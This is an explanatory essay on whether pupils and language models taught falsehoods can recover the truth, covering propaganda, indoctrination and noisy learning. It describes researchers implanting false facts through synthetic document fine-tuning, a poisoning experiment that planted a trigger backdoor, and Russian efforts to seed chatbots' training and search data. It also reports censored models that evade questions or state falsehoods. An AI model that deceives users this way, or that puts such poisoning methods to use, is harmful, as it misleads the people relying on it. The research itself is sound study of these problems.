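# Can a learner trained on falsehoods later recognise the truth?

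## What does it mean to be taught a falsehood and to recognise the truth later?

People take most of their beliefs from parents, teachers, books and friends, and check very little for themselves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on others even more, because almost everything they can state comes from text that somebody else wrote. Both kinds of learner pick up some falsehoods. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether learners can later find these errors. Computer scientists have recently begun to test this by deliberately teaching a model a falsehood and tracking what happens to it.

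False teaching is instruction that presents a falsehood as true, whether or not the teacher knows it is false. Four cases illustrate the range.

A biology pupil in 1950 learned that humans have 48 chromosomes, which biologists also believed. In December 1955 Joe Hin Tjio, working in Lund, Sweden, counted 46, and he and Albert Levan published the figure in 1956. A pupil whose school still used the old textbook in 1960 would have learned 48 from a teacher who meant no harm.

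A pupil might live in a country whose government has rewritten the history of a war. The pupil would find the same story in the textbook, the newspaper and the museum, and some of the people telling it would know that it is false.

The third learner is a language model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained it on invented documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. After the training, the model mostly used the wrong temperature.

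The last is a model whose developers trained it to deny something it had read. Chinese companies train their models to censor politically sensitive topics. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied what these models say about such topics, including the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The models often refused to answer, evaded the question or stated falsehoods, but now and then they answered correctly, which suggests that they still had the knowledge.

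The two pupils may never have come across the truth, but both models were first trained on text that contained it. The correct baking temperature, for example, appears throughout the ordinary text the cake model first learned from. Recognising the truth may therefore require a pupil to discover it, while the models would need to recover what they had learned before the later training.

### How a language model learns

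A language model is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Rehak (2025) explains in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that the program writes an answer by picking a very likely next word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text.

The weights get their values in pretraining, the first stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training program slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false, so a common error in the text gains probability in the same way as a common truth.

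Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent progress to refinements made after the initial training. The cake model also got its false fact through fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues had another model write tens of thousands of textbook passages, news articles and papers that took 450°F for granted, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained the cake model on the mixture. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning, and a false fact taught this way is called an implanted fact.

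A model can also read a claim in its prompt, the text a user or developer gives it. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation starts from the same model, but the effect within one conversation can be large. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each round. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had just written. What one conversation supports can therefore differ from what the weights support, and Slocum and colleagues found this with false facts. A model that had only read a false claim in its instructions used it in its work but often dropped it when challenged, while a fine-tuned model usually kept using it.

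### Four things that "recognising the truth" can mean

A learner who "now knows better" might be doing any of these:

- picking the true claim when someone shows it next to the false one;
- asserting the truth in reply to an open question, with no hint;
- acting on it, in a task where nobody mentions the claim;
- noticing that the earlier teaching was wrong.

Researchers have separate tests for most of them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a multiple-choice question with one true and one false option, an open question, and a comparison in which the model reads two full accounts and reasons about which is more likely. Averaging the three into one score, as the paper does, is convenient but hides any gap between picking and asserting. To test acting, Slocum and colleagues asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate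 a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

A model can calculate with a false law and still recognise it as false when asked to criticise it. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to an eighth. Under the true inverse square law, it falls to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly marked it as false. Running only one of these tests would have given the wrong idea of what the training had done.

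Noticing is the hardest of the four to test. In one challenge in *Believe It or Not*, the researchers tell the model that its recent training contained something false and instruct it to answer from common sense. If the model then answers correctly, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the model noticed the falsehood on its own, because the researchers had already told it there was one.

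Noticing that an earlier lesson was false also has the widest consequences. A former pupil can read that humans have 46 chromosomes, remember it, use it, and never notice that it contradicts the old textbook. Once the pupil makes the connection, everything else in that book becomes a little more doubtful. Noticing can also come before learning the truth, as when someone learns that the school lied about the war long before finding out what happened in it.

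### Three kinds of false teaching

The chromosome count of 48 was an isolated error. Nearly everything around it in the textbook was right, and biologists could correct it with a microscope and a good preparation of cells, neither of which depended on the count.

The rewritten war is a coherent falsehood, meaning that its parts agree with one another. The dates fit the speeches and the speeches fit the monuments, so a pupil who checks one part against another finds only confirmation. A small experiment suggests that coherence matters when language models learn falsehoods too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the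 probability, measured against all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, models of every size tested up to 86 million weights gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%, which shows no preference for the truth (the shortfall below 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter). These models are tiny by current standards, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random. The truth was still preferred to one false rule of a different construction, so consistency does not always remove the preference for truth.

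A teacher can mislead a pupil about the war without making any claim about it, by teaching falsehoods about whom to trust. Suppose the teacher says that foreign historians are paid to lie. The pupil then has a reason to distrust even an accurate foreign history, and the more it differs from the school version, the less credible it seems. The pupil needs independent evidence, meaning evidence whose credibility does not depend on the teaching being tested. Models may be misled in a similar way. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on contradictory text favoured the more frequent claim, or the source that looked more trustworthy. A falsehood about sources could therefore change which claim a model favours.

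Real teaching mixes these kinds of falsehood. The cake temperature is less isolated than it sounds, because the researchers surrounded each implanted fact with several paragraphs of background, supporting reasons and consequences. It is still far more isolated than a national history.

### What counts as a belief, and whether a model can have one

In this section, a belief is a state that leads a learner to assert a claim, reason from it and act on it across many situations. This modest definition is enough for comparing people with models. The philosopher Schwitzgebel defends a related view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that actual and possible behaviour, together with conscious experience, determine the facts about belief, and that the underlying machinery does not. The definition used here leaves out conscious experience.

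Attributing beliefs to a model does have some empirical content. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. From one group of answers the researchers inferred a single number, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak models did much worse. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, also found that larger models pass consistency checks on their stated beliefs more often. However, Smolin and Wilder's cases are judgements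 under uncertainty, and a model might be more or less consistent about a fact it was taught.

Many scholars think "belief" is the wrong word for language models, whatever such tests show. Rehak argues that a language model stores statistical relations between words, and that what the words mean cannot matter to it. On this view, its output does not aim at truth, and it is confused to call its errors "mistakes". Rehak concludes that a model cannot lie, since a liar must know the truth and choose to depart from it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, are also wary of the public saying that models "know" things, and speak of "internal probabilistic knowledge" instead. Another worry is that a system whose only input is text, with no perception or actions of its own, has nothing to connect its words to the world.

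Parts of this can be disputed on the facts. Rehak denies that these systems have any internal representation of a situation, but *The MASK Benchmark* cites a model trained on moves from the board game Othello that keeps a representation of the board. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein reply to several of the sceptical arguments, including the one about text without perception, but do not consider the evidence for belief decisive. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

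The dispute can stay open. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has real beliefs. On either view, we can ask whether the cake model writes 450 into the oven's code and whether a censored model sometimes gives the true account, and get an answer. Rehak could say that training made certain true sentences improbable for the censored model in some settings and left them probable in others, and the experimental results would be the same.

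### Looking for truth inside the model

Besides watching what a model does, researchers can examine its internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers, the successive stages of the computation, produces a long list of numbers: 4,096 of them at each word in one widely studied model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads some property, such as truth, from that list. To build one, researchers run the model on many sentences that they have labelled true or false and record the numbers. They then look for a set of multipliers, one per number, such that the weighted sum comes out high for true sentences and low for false ones. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability that a sentence is true is

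p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the list of numbers after subtracting its average over the training sentences, w is the list of multipliers, and w·h is the weighted sum. Researchers call w a "truth direction". The test is whether it also sorts sentences the probe has never seen.

A probe that passes shows that the model's activity contains information that separates the two groups of sentences, but that information may not be about truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers, these probes classified statements of the same form almost perfectly but got almost all negated ones wrong, because they had picked up something about the form of the sentence. Probes from the middle layers handled negation, but truth directions were reliable mainly for plain factual recall and were unreliable when judging a statement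 took intermediate steps, as in counting or arithmetic.

Researchers supply the labels used to train a probe, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the probe may therefore learn how people sort sentences rather than how the model does. If a model has no information about the city of Bissau, it treats "Bissau is in Congo" as neither true nor false, but a probe with only two answers has to choose one. Finding a signal also doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they shifted the model's activity along the direction a probe had found. The correct next word gained more probability than a random one, though the size of the effect varied a good deal with the kind of probe.

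*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared the multiple-choice answers of 12 models with a truth direction, a probe of their internal activity. On three tests of knowledge, the direction did worse than the answers in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26 points, which counts against treating a probe as a guide to what a model "really" believes. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat falsehoods common among people, the direction beat the answers in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. So a model can repeat a popular error while its internal activity favours the truth, at least among the fairly small models in the study. Armstrong and colleagues think that larger models' answers become as accurate as the direction.

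A probe that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge may not be detecting hidden disbelief. Slocum and colleagues built probes that could do this for most implanted falsehoods, but their invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have been responding to traces of that style. The researchers also use the model's behaviour to judge belief depth, their term for how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge.

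## How does false teaching differ from propaganda and indoctrination?

The wrong chromosome count and the rewritten history of the war were both false teaching. Only the war story was also propaganda, because it served a government, and indoctrination, because its teacher taught pupils to distrust other sources.

Propaganda is organised communication meant to serve the sender's ends by shaping what an audience thinks or does, and its content may be true or false. Indoctrination is teaching that leaves the learner unwilling or unable to weigh evidence that contradicts the lesson. Lying is saying what one believes to be false, usually to deceive.

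| | Must the content be false? | What does the sender intend? | Is belief the aim? | What happens to trust in other sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False teaching | Yes | Anything from honest instruction to deceit | Usually | Often nothing |
| Lying | The speaker must think it is | Usually to deceive | Usually | Often nothing |
| Indoctrination | No | Philosophers disagree | Yes, whatever the evidence | They lose their power to correct the learner |
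| Propaganda | No | To serve the sender's ends | Not always; obedience may be enough | It may stay the same, shift to the sender or collapse |

A lie can be true by accident. If a biology teacher in 1950 believed that humans have 48 chromosomes but told the class 46 as a prank, the teacher would have lied to them, even though 46 is the correct number.

The categories also overlap. Suppose a minister knows what happened in a war but orders schools to use a textbook with a false account, to keep the party in power. The minister is lying and producing propaganda. A teacher who believes the textbook and teaches from it is not lying, but this is still false teaching. If the pupils end up dismissing every foreign account without reading it, the school has indoctrinated them.

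### Three hard cases

The sincere teacher with the mistaken biology book is neither lying nor spreading propaganda. The lesson is indoctrination only if the class would still say 48 chromosomes when shown a good microscope slide. If the same teacher taught from the history book, equally sincerely, the lesson would be propaganda, because the ministry is the sender and the teacher is only its channel. To recognise it as propaganda, pupils would have to judge the ministry rather than the teacher's honesty.

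A wartime poster lists the towns the enemy has bombed, with correct dates and death tolls, but leaves out the towns its own side has bombed. Every sentence on it is true, so strictly speaking it contains no false teaching, but many viewers will still conclude that only the enemy bombs towns. Checking the poster line by line won't help them, because they need to know which towns it left out.

Physics teachers say that speeds add, so someone who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train doing 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the ground. According to relativity, the true speed is lower by less than the width of an atom per hour. A teacher who knows this and presents the rule as exact is knowingly teaching a falsehood, which looks bad on the first two points of the table. But the error is tiny, the rule brings pupils closer to the truth than they were, and a later physics course will correct it.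 It seems best to call this false teaching and accept that some false teaching does no harm. A teacher can avoid the problem by saying that speeds "very nearly" add.

### What makes a message propaganda?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *Propaganda* (1962) that modern propagandists do best with accurate facts, because an audience that catches them in a falsehood stops listening. They deceive people through how they interpret the facts and by hiding their intentions. Ellul also thought that propagandists want action more than opinions. Someone who has marched in a parade or informed on a neighbour will look for reasons to think it was right. However, Ellul also used the word for "sociological propaganda", the unplanned spread of a way of life through films, advertising and schools. This definition makes almost any upbringing propaganda and no longer distinguishes government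 campaigns from ordinary entertainment.

In 2002, the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross proposed a narrower definition, in which propaganda is a defective message used to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause. A message can be defective because it is false or because it connects ideas in a misleading way, so the definition covers the selective poster. The propagandist may be sincere. An accurate, well-argued government campaign for vaccination would not count as propaganda, however carefully officials had organised it. Whether this exclusion is a fault depends on whether "propaganda" should be a term of criticism. Under the neutral definition above, calling something propaganda doesn't imply that anything is wrong with it.

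The philosopher Jason Stanley was mainly concerned with democracies in *How Propaganda Works* (2015). He worried most about propaganda that invokes an ideal while working against it, as when politicians appeal to fair elections to justify rules that keep eligible citizens from voting. The speaker may believe every word. Stanley's account explains why such messages are hard to recognise, but it fits dictatorships less well. A portrait of the leader on every wall is surely propaganda, yet it need not invoke any ideal that it undermines.

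In their review *Authoritarian Propaganda*, Huang and Chen (2026) point out that the traditional definitions all treat propaganda as persuasion. They want a wider definition because much propaganda seems to work on people it does not convince.

### What makes teaching indoctrination?

Philosophers of education have tried to define indoctrination in four ways. In the 1970s, Ivan Snook defined it by the teacher's intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. The sincere history teacher is a problem for this view, because pupils may end up with closed minds even if nobody in the school wants that.

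Method alone doesn't distinguish indoctrination from other teaching, although others have pointed to drill, threats, or a ban on questions. Children learn the alphabet and the multiplication table by drill, and few people object. A clever teacher can also lead an open discussion to the same conclusion every time.

Antony Flew tied indoctrination to the content taught, specifically to doctrines, meaning claims that are false or that nobody knows to be true. This leaves out the teacher who presents correct physics as something no experiment could ever disprove.

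More recently, Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena have defined indoctrination by its outcome, a mind closed on a subject without good grounds. The drawback is that nobody can identify indoctrination by watching the lesson, since the same lesson may close one pupil's mind and make another sceptical. But the outcome is what matters for later correction, because a pupil who can still weigh evidence is able to correct false beliefs, whatever the teacher intended.

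### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Some propaganda persuades people. The effects of Nazi schooling, for example, still showed up in surveys half a century later. But a government can also benefit from messages that its citizens recognise as false.

Propaganda can signal a government's power even when people don't believe it. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang ran a survey experiment in China with crude, heavy-handed messages from a campaign then under way. Reading them could worsen people's opinion of the regime, yet it also made them less willing to protest. Huang argues that a government able to put tedious slogans everywhere shows how far it can reach. Citizens infer that it could also find and punish them, even if they recognise the slogans as nonsense. In Huang's earlier survey of Chinese college students, those with more exposure to political education were similarly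 no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

*Propaganda as Protest Prevention* reports another Chinese survey experiment, which varied how the regime responded to an environmental protest. Negative labels for the protesters didn't change people's view of the protest, but did change their willingness to join one. All these results rely on what people in an authoritarian state tell a researcher. Respondents frightened by the slogans might hide an intention to protest, which would make the deterrent look stronger than it is. According to *Doublespeak*, a study of China's abrupt changes of COVID policy in late 2022, slogans could also encourage citizens to protest against local officials who ignore a policy, by showing that the central government is serious about it.

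Propaganda can work without being believed, as Lisa Wedeen argued in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), a study of Syria under Hafez al-Assad. Official language hailed the president as, for example, the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anyone could have believed this, but the regime only needed people to act as if they did. Everyone who repeated the phrase became complicit, and everyone who heard it learned that others were obeying too, so those who privately disagreed could not find one another. An outsider may find it hard to tell pretence from belief in a police state, and some Syrians may have been sincere. Still, Wedeen's account is a reason not to treat public assertion as proof of belief. A pupil who recites the official history may never have accepted it, much as a censored model may give the official answer but retain the true one.

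In "Truth and Politics" (1967), Hannah Arendt argued that people who are constantly lied to eventually lose their sense of what is true and what is false, rather than coming to believe the lies. A government that lies to suit the moment must keep changing its story, and after enough changes every account looks equally doubtful, including the correct one. After a missile brought down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, for instance, Russian officials pointed to a Ukrainian fighter jet, and a Russian state arms maker later blamed a Ukrainian missile. Someone who gives up on knowing what happened has not accepted either version, but will not try to hold those who fired the missile responsible.

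Arendt based her claim on the history of totalitarian states rather than on measurements, and it would be hard to test without following people for years. It may also apply better to people than to models. In Krestnikov's small experiment, random errors interfered less with learning the true answer than one consistent false rule did.

### Missing voices and discredited voices

A learner who still wants the truth will need other sources. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two ways a community can cut its members off from those sources.

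In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing. This can happen without bad intent, as when someone gets the news from friends chosen for their company, but a censor can also do it on purpose. People in a bubble hear a lot of agreement and easily mistake it for confirmation. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's image of a reader who grows more confident with each identical copy of a newspaper. But one good conversation with an outsider may be enough to burst the bubble, because its members have no particular reason to distrust outsiders.

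Members of an echo chamber hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust non-members, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for doing so. This distrust reinforces itself. When insiders say that outsiders are dishonest, members discount whatever outsiders say against the insiders. With no credible critic left, the insiders look more reliable, and members give more weight to their next warning about outsiders.

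Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. One believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where the theory had grown decided he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

Some researchers doubt that echo chambers are common, because American conservatives and liberals visit many of the same news sites. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since people can read a newspaper every day and still think it corrupt. The biology pupil of 1960 was at most in a bubble, but the pupil whose teacher called foreign historians paid liars is in an echo chamber. Giving that pupil a foreign history book may make things worse. Nguyen thinks escaping an echo chamber can require rebuilding one's beliefs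 almost from the start.

Some philosophers object that the definition fits so many groups that everyone belongs to several echo chambers, most of them harmless. Nguyen's own discussion gives this some support, since he writes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to distrust most people around them. A group that distrusts outsiders may therefore be right to do so. If a belief comes from an echo chamber, outside criticism could not easily have corrected it. That is a reason to check the belief, but it is far from enough to show that the belief is false.

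### How a prediction disarms later evidence

A speaker can help build an echo chamber with a single sentence. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, studies speakers who make a claim and add that others will deny it. For example, a teacher might say, "The neighbouring country started the war, and foreign historians will tell you that we did."

A pupil is 80% sure that the neighbour started the war, which is odds of 4 to 1. Nobody has given her a warning. She assumes that a foreign historian would blame her own country with a probability of 10% if the neighbour really started it, and 90% if not. By the standard rule for updating on evidence, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

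new odds = 4 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.44

After reading one foreign history, her confidence has dropped from 80% to about 31%.

Now suppose she has accepted the warning and takes it to mean that foreign historians would blame her country whatever had happened. She then expects the accusation with 90% probability either way, so the ratio is 1 and reading the book leaves her at 80%.

Her trust in the teacher can also rise. Suppose she was 70% sure that the teacher understands foreign historians. A teacher who understands them would predict them correctly 90% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 50% of the time. When the prediction comes true, she becomes 81% sure (0.63 out of 0.78). She will then give more weight to this teacher's next warning.

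The tactic is disturbing because the pupil never makes a mistake in her reasoning. In a book chapter also called *Evidential Preemption*, Begby argues that whenever it is rational to accept the speaker's claim, it is rational to accept the warning too. He calls the effect "epistemic inoculation".

*Against Evidential Preemption* (2026), a critical reply, grants that speakers often use this tactic, but it is less clear that the tactic should work on a careful listener. If the teacher only predicts that foreign historians will disagree, the pupil learns of the disagreement from the prediction and should lose some confidence immediately. The book gives her no further reason for doubt later only because she has already counted the disagreement against the claim. To leave her at 80%, the teacher must make the much stronger claim that the historians would say the same thing even if it were false.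 Begby answers, in a passage that the reply quotes, that a sensible speaker who knows the opposing view and still makes the claim presumably has grounds for thinking the two compatible. This answer is reasonable when a doctor warns a patient about what an internet forum will say, but weak when the speaker profits from the listener's belief.

The rise in trust also has a weakness, because the pupil considered only whether the teacher was knowledgeable or ignorant, not whether the teacher was honest. A dishonest teacher who had read the foreign books would predict their contents as well as an honest one, so a correct prediction is no evidence against deceit.

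### Propaganda planted for language models

Some propaganda now seems to be aimed at language models. The best-known case is the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consists of about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder reported that one of the sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network appeared to exist to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

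Another Russian operation provides more direct evidence of such intentions. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. According to *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the documents describe plans for websites resembling Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages for Germany.

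A planted page can enter a chatbot's training text and alter the model's weights, or the chatbot can find the page in a live web search and read it as part of the prompt. The second case is easier to correct, because a developer can block a website from search results at once but cannot simply delete what a model has learned in training.

Public discussion has often confused propaganda that chatbots find through search with falsehoods they were trained on. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Moscow-based news network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in the rest. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating "retrieved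 data", meaning the material chatbots find through search. Meduza changed this to training data in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, with four runs of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a caution. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. Almost all the citations came in reply to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories and had not been covered by the mainstream press. They call these gaps in coverage "data voids" and conclude that the gaps, rather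 than grooming, explain the citations.

Their figures are convincing, but they don't quite support the conclusion. Someone who wanted to groom chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers, so citations clustered in data voids are consistent with both explanations. Citations also show only what a search found. A model could repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anything.

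Later audits have used many more questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the propaganda even when the question was about one of its themes, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The think tank Demos reported a worse result from 3,000 answers by five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six supported claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, and another 31% used its stories without mentioning where they came from. Demos tested only claims from that outlet, such as a story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and few reliable sources had probably written about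 them. The results differ mostly because the audits used different kinds of questions. For someone with an ordinary question about the war, Greene and Shapiro's low rate is the better guide.

The evidence on training is thinner. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of its billions of pages. To test whether a model had absorbed such material, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. The archive had stored at least 17 copies of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model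 reproduced it almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model does not necessarily learn what is in the archive. The test could not cover Pravda itself, because the network published most of its pages after the model's training data ended.

The researchers predict that Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. They cite an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model. But that experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else in their training text, whereas a false story about Ukraine has to compete with a huge number of other documents on the same war. Developers can also filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing Pravda sites and other Russian state propaganda before training.

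### State media that models absorb anyway

A government can influence language models without targeting them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media into training data and model outputs across six studies. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages shared with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese portion and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

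Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, with nothing to show where the wording came from. Like the stack of identical newspapers, these copies add no independent evidence. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting each one, so one ministry's text can influence the model as much as text from many independent sources.

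Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2, a small open model with little Chinese in its training, additional pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. After 64,000 scripted articles, a model's answer changed from describing China as an autocracy to denying that it was one and describing it as a democracy.

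Nobody outside the companies can repeat this with a commercial model, so the researchers compared languages instead. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants judged the answers without knowing which was which. They rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

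The comparison of languages is suggestive, but people who write in Chinese may think better of China with or without state propaganda. The Llama experiment partly addresses this, because scripted articles had a larger effect than other Chinese text. The studies also measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer can be true. Denying that China is an autocracy comes close to a taught falsehood, while praise for a leader's record may be more like the selective poster.

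For now, a user who reads two languages can ask a question in both and compare the answers. Waight and colleagues warn that companies could remove the differences, for instance by silently translating every question into English. Users would then lose this check, even though the state's text would still be in the training data.

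## When can the truth be recovered from a mixture of true and false teaching?

A learner who hears only a false account of a war has nothing to correct it with, but most learners hear a mixture of true and false teaching. A school that lies about one war may teach chemistry well, and a model's training text usually includes accounts of an event besides the government's. Learners can sometimes sort the true from the false without outside help. Their success depends more on how the false lessons relate to each other than on what proportion of the lessons are false.

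### When the errors are random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when the teacher makes random mistakes. They imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and report whether that person was smuggling. Sometimes the inspectors miss a hidden stash, or blame someone whose bag another person used to smuggle. Each report has the same probability η (eta) of being wrong, independently of the other reports.

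The official has a list of N possible rules, such as "nervous travellers with new suitcases are smugglers", and one of them is correct. If the reports were always right, the official could cross off every rule that any report contradicted. With mistakes this fails, because a single wrong report would eliminate the correct rule. The official should instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports. Angluin and Laird proved that this works if the number of examples, m, is large enough:

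m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

The tolerance is ε (epsilon), so the official will accept any rule that misjudges less than a fraction ε of travellers. The risk that an unlucky sample of travellers leads to a worse rule is at most δ (delta). N sits inside a logarithm, so m grows slowly as the list of rules gets longer. With the values used below, going from a thousand rules to a million raises m by only about 65%.

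The factor (1 − 2η) comes from comparing a bad rule with the correct one. The correct rule disagrees with a report only when the report is wrong, which happens at rate η. A rule that misjudges a fraction d of travellers disagrees either when the rule is wrong and the report right, or when the rule is right and the report wrong:

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

An unacceptable rule has d of at least ε, so its disagreement rate is higher than the correct rule's by at least ε(1 − 2η). The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, which is why ε and (1 − 2η) are squared. The 2N/δ allows for the chance that one of the many bad rules looks good by luck.

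For 1,000 rules, a tolerance of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of reports that are wrong | Correct rule disagrees with | A bad rule disagrees with at least | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% of reports | 26% of reports | about 5,900 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | about 53,000 |
| 45% | 45% | 46% | about 212,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no finite number |

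With perfect reports, crossing off rules would take about 100 examples. Mistakes raise that number, but a learner with enough examples can overcome them even when 45% of what the teacher says is wrong. At 50%, the reports give no information about which rule is right. The official needs fewer examples than the table shows, since Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

The official doesn't have to know the error rate beforehand and can, in principle, estimate it from the reports. The correct rule disagrees with the reports exactly as often as the reports are wrong, and every other rule disagrees more often, so the lowest rate of disagreement on the list is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird turn this into a procedure that starts with the guess that η is below 1/4, tests it on a batch of examples, and moves on to 3/8, 7/16 and so on if the guess fails.

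This is encouraging, but the assumptions are strong. The correct rule must be on the list, the mistakes must be independent, and an average error rate below half isn't enough. Angluin and Laird describe a case with two kinds of example. The teacher is wrong 60% of the time on the first kind, which makes up 10% of the lessons, and 48% of the time on the second, which makes up the rest. The average error rate is 49.2%, yet the rule that best fits the lessons is wrong about the rarer kind. Similarly, if a school's lessons are nearly all accurate but mostly false about one war, a pupil who believes what is taught most often on each subject will be right about chemistry but wrong about the war.

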